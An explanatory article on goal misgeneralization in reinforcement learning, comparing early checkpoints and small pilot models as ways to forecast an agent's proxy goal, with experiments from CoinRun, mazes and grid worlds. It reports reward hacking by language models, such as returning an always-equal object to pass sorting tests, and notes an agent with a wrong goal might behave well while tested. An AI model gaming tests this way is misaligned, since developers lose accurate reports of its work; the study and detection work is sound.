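# Early Checkpoints or Pilot Models: Two Ways to Anticipate the Proxy Goal of a Training Run

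## What is a proxy goal, and what are the two ways to look for one early?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or a set of programming exercises, and a scoring rule returns a number, called the reward, for what it did. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights (the numerical parameters of its neural network) to make rewarded actions more likely. Over many repetitions, the agent's way of acting, called its policy, brings in more reward.

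High reward shows that a policy works in the training environments, but not what the agent would do elsewhere, because two policies can earn the same reward in training and behave differently in a new situation. One may pursue the intended goal, which is what the developers want the agent to do. The other may pursue a proxy goal (or proxy), a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in the training environments. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy in new situations even though the training reward was correct.

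Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with enemies and obstacles, and put the coin that earns the reward at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through the levels capably, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

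Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define an agent's goal as a task that its behaviour amounts to performing well, whether or not the network represents that task. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. One of their agents learnt to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties.

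The difference between goals can be a matter of degree. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, though it still collected some apples. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires that the policy look goal-directed by a statistical criterion and earn low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

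### Environments that separate the two goals

When the coin is at the end of every level, nobody can tell from the agent's play which goal it follows. A level with the coin halfway along can show which one. Such a level is a distinguishing environment, one in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different actions.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the idea exact. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a level can never penalize perfect pursuit of the proxy. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. (Return is the total reward over an episode, with later reward counting for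 less.)

A short calculation shows how a proxy goal can persist through training. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and let a share α of the training levels be distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some tolerance ε of the best average return, so the proxy policy is good enough to pass whenever α is no larger than ε. If one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, ignoring the intended goal entirely lowers the average return by at most 0.001. In deployment, the share of distinguishing situations may rise to β, and the same policy can then fall short by more than β times C.

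This proves that training can end in a proxy policy, but it doesn't show how often that will happen. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to chance and to the model's inductive biases, the kinds of solution its architecture and training algorithm favour. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage because they may rest on simpler features than the intended goal or supply reward more often along the way.

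Chance affects a training run through the seed, the random number that fixes the run's initial weights and data order. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. They changed only the seed between runs, though in their set-up it also determined the training mazes. After training, they offered each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most were still good at getting through the maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek favour the explanation that yellow reaches the network as a mixture of red and green, and that some agents learned to detect the line through one colour channel and some through the other.

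### When the reward itself is at fault

In reward hacking, an agent also earns reward without doing the intended task, but it does so by exploiting a fault in the reward itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from reasonable ones used in environments with glitches that let an agent bypass the challenge, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that an incorrect specification leads to reward hacking, whereas an underspecified one, which fits several goals at once, makes goal misgeneralization possible.

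To check for reward hacking, one can go through the actions that earned reward in training and ask whether the developers would have marked any of them wrong. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. One exploit was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, which let a program pass a sorting test without sorting anything. Any developer who read that program would reject it, so this is reward hacking.

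In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics questions where the correct answer was always option A, so every rewarded answer was right. When they shuffled the options, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right. The same model got 67% right after training on shuffled options. Despite the paper's title, this is goal misgeneralization by the definitions above. Mishra and colleagues also call it that, and add that the language-model literature uses "reward hacking" for the whole family of such failures. The two failures can occur in the same system, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

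A proxy goal is easily confused with a proxy reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "proxy reward" to mean the imperfect signal on which developers train a model. A proxy goal is one the agent itself has, and it can arise even when the training signal has no flaws.

The distinction matters because some of the best evidence on early warning concerns reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues asked checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, whether given programs were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and why. When a checkpoint rarely hacked but scored high on these questions, heavy hacking tended to follow. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used small training runs to predict when hacking would take over in larger ones.

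Hacking is easier to track than a proxy because it happens during training, where researchers who have a better test than the training reward can count hacks at each step. Deng and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. A proxy under a correct reward is much harder to observe, because in the training environments it leads to nearly the same actions as the intended goal. Success in forecasting hacks is therefore only indirect evidence that developers can forecast proxies.

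### Why developers cannot randomize everything

If developers knew that an agent was relying on the coin's position, they could easily fix the problem by moving the coin in some of the training levels, but they usually do not know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers do not know the proxy or the distinguishing levels in advance, but can train in such levels once they find them and can trust the reward there.

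Developers also cannot randomize every feature, because they can vary only what they have thought of and what their simulator can change. In a maze task by Langosco and colleagues, the maze's layout and size, the goal's position and the background textures all varied during training, but the agent still learnt to look for a yellow object when the designers might have wanted a line. Few designers would have thought to randomize the colour channel.

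Broad random sampling also does little if it rarely varies the feature that matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid-world tasks by generating training levels at random and varying the share that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. Agents kept misgeneralizing until that share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. An automated adversary that picks levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return did better in most cases, and it needed no knowledge of the proxy. But in the main experiments it could only increase the frequency of distinguishing levels that the random generator had already produced, and in the most complex task poor estimates of the shortfall sometimes made it choose the wrong levels.

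So there is good reason to identify the proxy before training ends, because developers who know what the proxy is can build distinguishing environments for it and add them to the training.

### Two forecasts

The main run is the full-scale training run whose final goal developers want to anticipate. They can inspect an early checkpoint of that run, saved at a given training fraction, which is the share of the planned training completed by then. Or they can inspect a pilot, a separate model that they train to learn about the main run, usually smaller or trained for less time. The goal they attribute to the checkpoint or pilot is called a reading. With both methods, taking a reading is difficult when nobody knows which proxy to test for.

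Both methods are forecasts because developers use them before the finished model exists, and the two can go wrong in different ways.

A checkpoint forecast must still hold at the end of the same run. The checkpoint and the finished model have the same seed and size and, unless the developers change the plan, the same reward and environments, so they differ only in further training. But further training can change the goal. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent first headed for a corner of its grid, where the goal often lay, and only later went straight to the goal wherever it was. A rapid shift of this kind from one stable behaviour or internal solution to another is called a phase change, and a forecast made before it may identify a goal that the agent later drops. In *Understanding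 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one object and then another, and found that preferences for features of the first object persisted after the second stage.

A forecast from a pilot must carry over to a different run. Developers can train the pilot to the end, so they don't have to guess how the rest of its training would change it. But the pilot differs from the main run in its seed, usually in its size or length, and perhaps in its environments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a finding about one checkpoint might not hold after retraining with a different seed, and their maze experiments suggest that the seed alone may change the result.

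A single pilot is thus a weak guide when seeds disagree, but a group of pilots can at least show how often each goal turns up. Deng and colleagues forecast a range of outcomes this way. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would begin under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. However, all the runs drew on the same pool of prompts, so the pilots resembled their target more closely than developers can always expect.

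No published study appears to compare the two forecasts on the same main run. Deng and colleagues excluded checkpoints of the target run by design, and Beigi and colleagues used earlier checkpoints to forecast later ones.

The methods differ in how much computing they require as well as in reliability. Pilots need extra computing before the main run begins. Checkpoints are a by-product of the main run, but that run has already used some of its computing budget by the time a checkpoint gives a bad result, and developers may then have to repair or restart it. The sections below examine how well an early checkpoint predicts the later model and how well a pilot predicts the main run, then compare the computing each method requires, including any repairs or restarts.

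## How is a goal read off an unfinished or small agent?

Developers can look for an agent's goal in its behaviour, by running it in distinguishing environments, or in its activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. Both methods need only a saved copy of the agent, so they work the same way on a checkpoint and on a pilot. But according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

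### The behavioural test

A behavioural test begins with a list of candidate proxies. These include anything that accompanied the reward throughout training, such as a position, a colour or a neighbouring object, and any step on the way to the reward. For example, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes that held twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

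The developers then build environments that distinguish each candidate goal from the others. In CoinRun, moving the coin isn't enough, because an agent that runs past it might be trying either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To separate these two candidates, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so "move right" was the better description.

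Apart from the feature under test, the new levels should be no harder than the old ones, because otherwise a drop in the score could reflect the added difficulty. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids written as text, and checked for unwanted sensitivity to changes that don't affect difficulty. They rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance.

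The next step is to run the agent many times, because the result of a single episode may be due to chance. Brown and Young tested their maze agents on every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all, with 100 episodes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it had reached neither after 200 steps.

Finally, the developers score every episode once under the intended goal and once under each proxy. The scores need a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than this baseline. That need not mean it wanted the coin. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports a standard agent that did 3.63% better than expected, and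 suggests that it may only have been good at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The developers should also exclude episodes that leave the agent no choice. Langosco and colleagues offered their maze agent a yellow gem and a red line, and excluded mazes where the only way to the gem led through the line. In the remaining mazes, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

With enough pairs, it can be possible to rank goals. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(s_A − s_B), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although training had not required this. However, each agent had only one seed.

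### Wrong goal or no goal yet?

An early checkpoint may do badly under every goal on the list because it can't yet play the game. The invented results below show how to recognize this. Four agents each play 100 ordinary levels of a game like CoinRun, with the coin at the far end, and 100 distinguishing levels, with the coin somewhere else. A distinguishing level ends when the agent reaches the coin or the far end, or when time runs out. If reaching a goal is worth 1, the average return on these levels is the "coin first" count divided by 100 under the intended goal, and the "far end first" count divided by 100 under the proxy.

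| Agent | Ordinary levels solved | Coin first | Far end first | Neither | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, half-trained | 12 | 8 | 11 | 81 | None yet |
| B | 95 | 21 | 72 | 7 | Proxy: far end |
| C | 94 | 89 | 4 | 7 | Intended goal |
| D | 93 | 10 | 9 | 81 | None of the listed goals |

Suppose that a skilled agent that ignores the coin would still run into it on 20 of the distinguishing levels. Agent B's 21 coins are then no sign that it seeks the coin, and its 72 arrivals at the far end point to the proxy. Agent A collected even fewer coins than B, but that isn't evidence of a worse goal, because A also fails on the ordinary levels, where both goals lead to the same place. Its failures on the distinguishing levels therefore don't show which goal it prefers. Under this competence check, an agent that cannot solve ordinary levels gets no reading.

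Agent D passes the check but reaches neither goal. It may have a goal that nobody listed, or its skills may not carry over to the new levels. Shah and colleagues propose counting a model as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. To tell which explanation is right, developers could therefore train a copy of agent D briefly on levels with moved coins. If it learns quickly, the skill was there, and it is worth continuing to look for another goal.

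Published examples do not always make this distinction. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that got stuck when the goal or the lava in its grid moved, and presents this as goal misgeneralization. It looks more like a loss of capability, unless someone can name a goal that getting stuck serves.

Langosco and colleagues quantified the distinction by comparing two explanations of a path τ through a grid. The first is that an agent is trying to reach some goal R, so the probability of the path is the sum over all possible goals of p(τ | R) times the prior probability of R. The second is that the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule for acting without a goal, so the sum is over such rules instead. The probability of being an agent was above 99.9% for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its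 starting point moved. The calculation also gives a probability for each goal, but developers must first list every possible goal, and the sums become intractable in a large environment.

Shah and colleagues took a more practical measurement at several points during one training run. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing, so the best policy was to hold back when trees were scarce. They scored the agent's affinity for trees at each number of trees remaining, where 0 roughly matches random behaviour and 1 roughly matches always going for a tree. Late in training, the affinity was near 0 when six or fewer trees remained. That score alone can't distinguish an agent that spares scarce trees from one that hasn't learnt to chop. The scores with seven or more trees served as the competence check, because the trained agent's affinity rose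 sharply there, which an agent acting at random could not match.

### Proxies that nobody listed

A behavioural test can compare only the goals on its list, and this is its main limit. An agent may also score well under a listed proxy because that proxy coincides with its real goal in the test levels. For example, "move to the wall" and "move right" coincide unless the agent can pass through the wall. Arghal and colleagues note that an experimenter who can freely design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. But this result assumes, among other things, that the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly, and they doubt that this holds for agents built on language models. They also warn that a system with the wrong goal might behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal.

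Arghal and colleagues found a proxy that few people would have listed in advance. They placed a key in a grid with no door, where it was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learnt from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the candidate proxy goals for a language model include goals suggested by text it was trained on long before reinforcement learning.

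Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, can help extend the list of candidate goals. If the network closely tracks a feature that isn't part of the task, that feature is a reasonable candidate, and developers can then build a distinguishing environment for it.

### Attribution

Attribution estimates how much each input or activation contributed to one of a neural network's outputs. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied it to the value estimate of an agent trained on CoinRun for about two billion time steps. The value estimate is the network's prediction of future reward, which in CoinRun amounts to the chance of getting the coin.

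The simplest approach would be to ask how much the estimate changes when one activation changes slightly, but that sensitivity can depend on how strong the activation already is. Hilton and colleagues therefore averaged it while scaling all the activations of a layer up from zero to their actual levels. If a is the list of activations and F(a) the resulting value estimate, the attribution to activation i is

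aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα.

These contributions add up exactly to F(a) − F(0), the difference that the layer's activations make to the estimate. A channel is a grid of activations that responds to the same pattern at each place in the image. Grouping the contributions by channel revealed detectors for coins, enemies, buzzsaws, walls, boxes and the edges of platforms.

To test one of the detectors, they edited the weights so that its buzzsaw signal no longer reached later layers. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.2% of levels to them. The network therefore had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had missed, and a list of candidates drawn from attribution may also be incomplete.

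Attribution is also least reliable where proxies are most likely, which is among features that appear together. In CoinRun, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues note that if the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be similar in training, but the attributions would be very different. For the agent that ignored moved coins, an attribution map by Langosco and colleagues highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The wall was therefore a sensible candidate, but the test with a permeable wall showed that the agent was not heading for it. A policy and its value estimate can depend on different proxies, so a candidate drawn from the value estimate still needs a behavioural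 test.

Hilton and colleagues could find interpretable features only in agents that had trained on many different levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to arise when, and only when, training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and they could find detectors for objects. To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's main features made sense. The average share rose from 20% with 100 levels to about 84% with 100,000. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted and used irrelevant background objects to keep track.

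The ratings were rough. For one agent, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven", and it seems to have had little direct testing since.

### Probes and interventions

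A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about an agent's situation, such as the position of the goal, from the agent's activations. A linear probe can only add up the activations with fixed weights, so it works only if the information is there in a simple form, and it can miss information that is there in a more complicated one. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the language model's internal map of its grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of the cells correctly, and a two-layer probe identified 75.7%.

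The reconstructed maps help with the problem of weak agents. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. Many of the model's failures are therefore consistent with an agent that pursues the intended goal but has an imprecise idea of where things are. Such an agent could easily seem to have no goal if judged by its behaviour alone.

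Because a successful probe doesn't show that the agent acts on the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested a network this way that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, and the finished agent sometimes went there even when the cheese was elsewhere.

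Before looking inside the agent, the researchers examined its behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and that square. The agent apparently had two goals, and the maze determined which one it followed. A test that always put the cheese close to the agent's route, or always far from it, would have revealed only one of them.

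In a layer halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels that were most active where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. The agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This suggests that the channels influenced behaviour mainly by representing the cheese's position. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

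This control was only partial. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. Later results for a language model were less encouraging. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations to make it seem that the agent or the goal had moved, but the model's actions changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

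Another option is to train a policy that people can read directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the observation. The tree showed that the agent had not learnt to look for the goal, and tests with moved goals later confirmed this. Developers could train a pilot like this with little compute, but if the main run trains a neural network, they would have to show that the tree and the network learn the same proxy.

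### Inspecting a checkpoint and inspecting a pilot

If an early checkpoint fails the competence check, a behavioural test can't show its goal. Its internal features may be undeveloped too, though this is an inference from studies of finished agents. Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels, not the length of training, and Mini and colleagues studied a network that had trained for 200 million steps. If features form because they help an agent cope with varied levels, they probably take time to form. Failing to find a coin detector in an early checkpoint would then be weak evidence that the finished agent won't have one.

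Developers can train a pilot until it is competent, but they may be tempted to train it on few levels. In the experiment by Hilton and colleagues, agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of unseen ones. Such a pilot would pass a competence check on its training levels and might then fail in distinguishing environments merely because they were new. The check should therefore use ordinary levels that the pilot has never played.

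A pilot trained on few levels would probably also have features that are hard to interpret. If a simulator can generate levels easily, it is better to shrink the network than to cut the number of levels. A smaller network may even be easier to inspect. Hilton and colleagues used five convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for patterns) instead of the usual twelve, and found that this put most of the object detectors in a single layer.

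## What can pilots vary that the main run cannot?

Developers can test a checkpoint in any environment they can build, but they can't change the environments it learned in. With pilots, they can vary the training environment too. Suppose two groups of pilots differ only in whether the coin moves during training, and only the pilots trained with a fixed coin ignore it afterwards. Then the fixed position caused the proxy, and moving the coin during training prevents it. Each group needs several pilots, because a difference between two single pilots could also come from their random seeds.

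Testing alone can still reveal a lot, as Langosco and colleagues showed with their CoinRun agent. It had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value and guides the actor's training. They fed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with or without a visible coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the test with a permeable end wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall. The critic's proxy was therefore the wall, whereas the actor's was moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases.

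A developer could run all of these tests on a checkpoint. But the tests can't show what in the training produced the two proxies, because the coin was next to a wall and at the right-hand end in every training level. The developer has to train another agent to find out whether placing the coin differently would have led to a different goal.

Developers can copy a checkpoint from the main run and train the copy, called a branch, under changed conditions. A branch shows whether the change removes a proxy that the agent already has, but not whether the proxy would have arisen if the conditions had been different from the start.

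### Sweeps of a single feature

In a sweep, researchers train a series of agents and change one setting from run to run. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of CoinRun training levels that had a randomly placed coin. Agents ran past the coin much less often when the share was 2% than when it was zero, and larger shares reduced this further. The researchers also counted how often each agent died or got stuck on the training levels, to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

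Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment but varied how widely the coin could be placed. They trained agents with ten seeds and tested them in 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

Agents in mazes needed more variation during training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Developers therefore can't apply 2% of levels or 20% of positions as a rule for another task, and need pilots that train on the task in question.

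These CoinRun sweeps also don't fully identify the cause, because moving the coin separates it from the wall and the right-hand end at once. To tell which matters, developers could train one group of pilots with the coin at the right-hand end but no wall beside it, and another with the coin beside similar walls throughout the level.

The feature that matters may be one that isn't visible in the environment, such as episode length. Shah and colleagues used 25-step episodes to train the agent that gathered too many shields. They then trained more agents in the same grid with episodes of 100 and 200 steps, using ten seeds for each length and at least 3 billion steps per agent. They dropped the best and worst seed for each length and tested the other eight in 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters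 were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random.

The objects and the rewards were the same in all three cases. Episode length mattered because the agents often needed more than 25 steps to destroy all the monsters, so only the longer episodes included time without monsters. Shortening a pilot's episodes, an obvious way to save computing, can therefore make its prediction wrong. In this grid, a pilot with 25-step episodes would have pointed to a proxy that agents don't acquire in a main run with 200-step episodes.

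### Levels chosen by an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in finer steps, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and added runs with no distinguishing levels and runs with only distinguishing levels. They used three tasks. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

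This sweep produced the thresholds given earlier for random levels, and the dish task was the one where 1% was enough. Such thresholds depend on the task, the training method and, to some extent, the length of training, so developers have to measure them. In the dish task, agents that trained for much longer needed slightly fewer distinguishing levels, so a short pilot may overstate the share that the main run needs.

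The adversary introduced earlier picks the levels where the current policy π has the highest regret:

regret(π, level) = best return(level) − return(π, level).

The adversary estimates the regret of newly generated levels, stores those with the highest regret, and trains the agent on the stored levels. A more flexible version also randomly edits the stored levels and keeps the edited copies if their regret is high. An agent that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere, so levels of the second kind accumulate until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

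In the corner task, every version of the adversary prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing, while random selection needed 10%. The editing version did best when it knew the exact best return for each level, which the researchers computed with a graph algorithm. It was then robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. When the researchers also allowed edits that turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, it could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the generator produced none.

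In most real tasks, nobody can compute the best return, so the practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved in each level. This failed in the chest task, where the editing adversary did worse than random selection. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return by luck. The estimated best return was therefore too low, and the levels the agent most needed seemed to have little left to learn from.

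If the main run will train on random levels, a pilot that trains against an adversary is a poor forecast of the main run's goal, because the pilot may end up with a different one. But if most of the levels in the store have the cheese away from the corner, developers have good reason to suspect that the corner is the proxy goal, even if nobody had listed it as a candidate.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

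A sweep shows what happens at the settings researchers tried. Brown and Young attempted the more general task of predicting an agent's preferences from a description of its training.

Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. There were 12 possible objects: a cross, diamond, plus or ring, each in black, red or blue. The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each use one colour channel and should give mirror-image results.

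The first analysis covered 108 agents, 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage. The second added agents that had trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298. Some of the 276 test pairs included a colour or shape that no agent had been rewarded for. Each agent's choices were still consistent enough to predict, so it makes sense to ask where the preferences came from.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But this depended on the combination of shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of any shape, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

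By contrast, Langosco and colleagues' maze agent usually chose an object with the right colour over one with the right shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to convolutional networks, which other researchers have found to favour shape when classifying images. But both groups used convolutional networks, so this can't be the whole explanation. It would be unwise to assume that agents generally favour one feature over the other, so a pilot should use the network type and the kind of images planned for the main run.

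Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To check whether this held generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents trained the same way, except that another feature replaced it. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher in the first group than in the second.

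When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it learnt to value the new one. An agent that first learnt to seek a red object of another shape and then trained on a red cross valued red more, and crosses far less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages mattered in such cases, but the researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

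The reward curve doesn't show any of this. Reward often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some runs it didn't fall at all, because the agent was already seeking a feature of the new goal.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young explain these patterns with what they call latent policy gradients. The idea is to replace the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers and to simulate how training changes that list. An object is a list φ of ones and zeros that records which of ten features it has (four colours and six shapes). Its value to the agent is

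v(φ) = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers, called the saliency matrix, that sets how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. If only this object is present, the agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function again.

Simulated training raises p + τh(p) by small steps. The entropy h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so this term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets its strength. The direction of each step is

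(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ.

The steps become zero when v reaches 1/τ. Since they all point in the direction Sᵀφ, the end point of a stage is easy to calculate:

w(new) = w(old) + [(1/τ − v(old)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The term 1/τ − v(old) is the value the goal object still lacks. Training adds this amount and divides it among the object's features according to their saliency. The table applies the rule to the saliencies Brown and Young fitted, with w starting at zero and values in units of 1/τ. The results are approximate because their fitted starting value is slightly negative and their simulation takes a limited number of steps.

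| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | −0.05 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The rule reproduces the observed patterns. Training on a red cross gives the shape two thirds of the value, and training on a red diamond gives the colour slightly more than half. When training on a blue diamond is followed by training on a red cross, blue and diamonds keep most of their value, because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

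If the agent is trained on a red diamond first, a red cross already has some value, so there is less left to learn and the cross shape gains only 0.25. By this calculation, the red diamond is worth 1.17 and the red cross 1.00, so the agent would prefer the red diamond even though its latest training rewarded only the red cross.

A distractor adds to the gradient a second term that lowers the value of the distractor's features. In this model, training reduces the value of an unrewarded feature mainly when the agent meets it separately from the goal, and a distinguishing environment makes that possible.

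Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 parameters to all 298 agents together. In 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often. The figure was 79.0% when they ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

They also fitted the model to one-stage agents only and used it to predict the two-stage agents. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed probabilities agree. The model's error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the last stage and 0.378 for a guess that gave every outcome the same probability. This suggests that short training pipelines can help predict longer ones, which is encouraging for pilots. But if the main run has several stages, a pilot that copies only the last one may miss goals from the earlier stages.

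However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, with an error of 0.202 in the same test. When the researchers fitted both versions to all the agents, the errors were 0.153 and 0.151. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the whole training history matters than for this particular account of how one stage builds on another.

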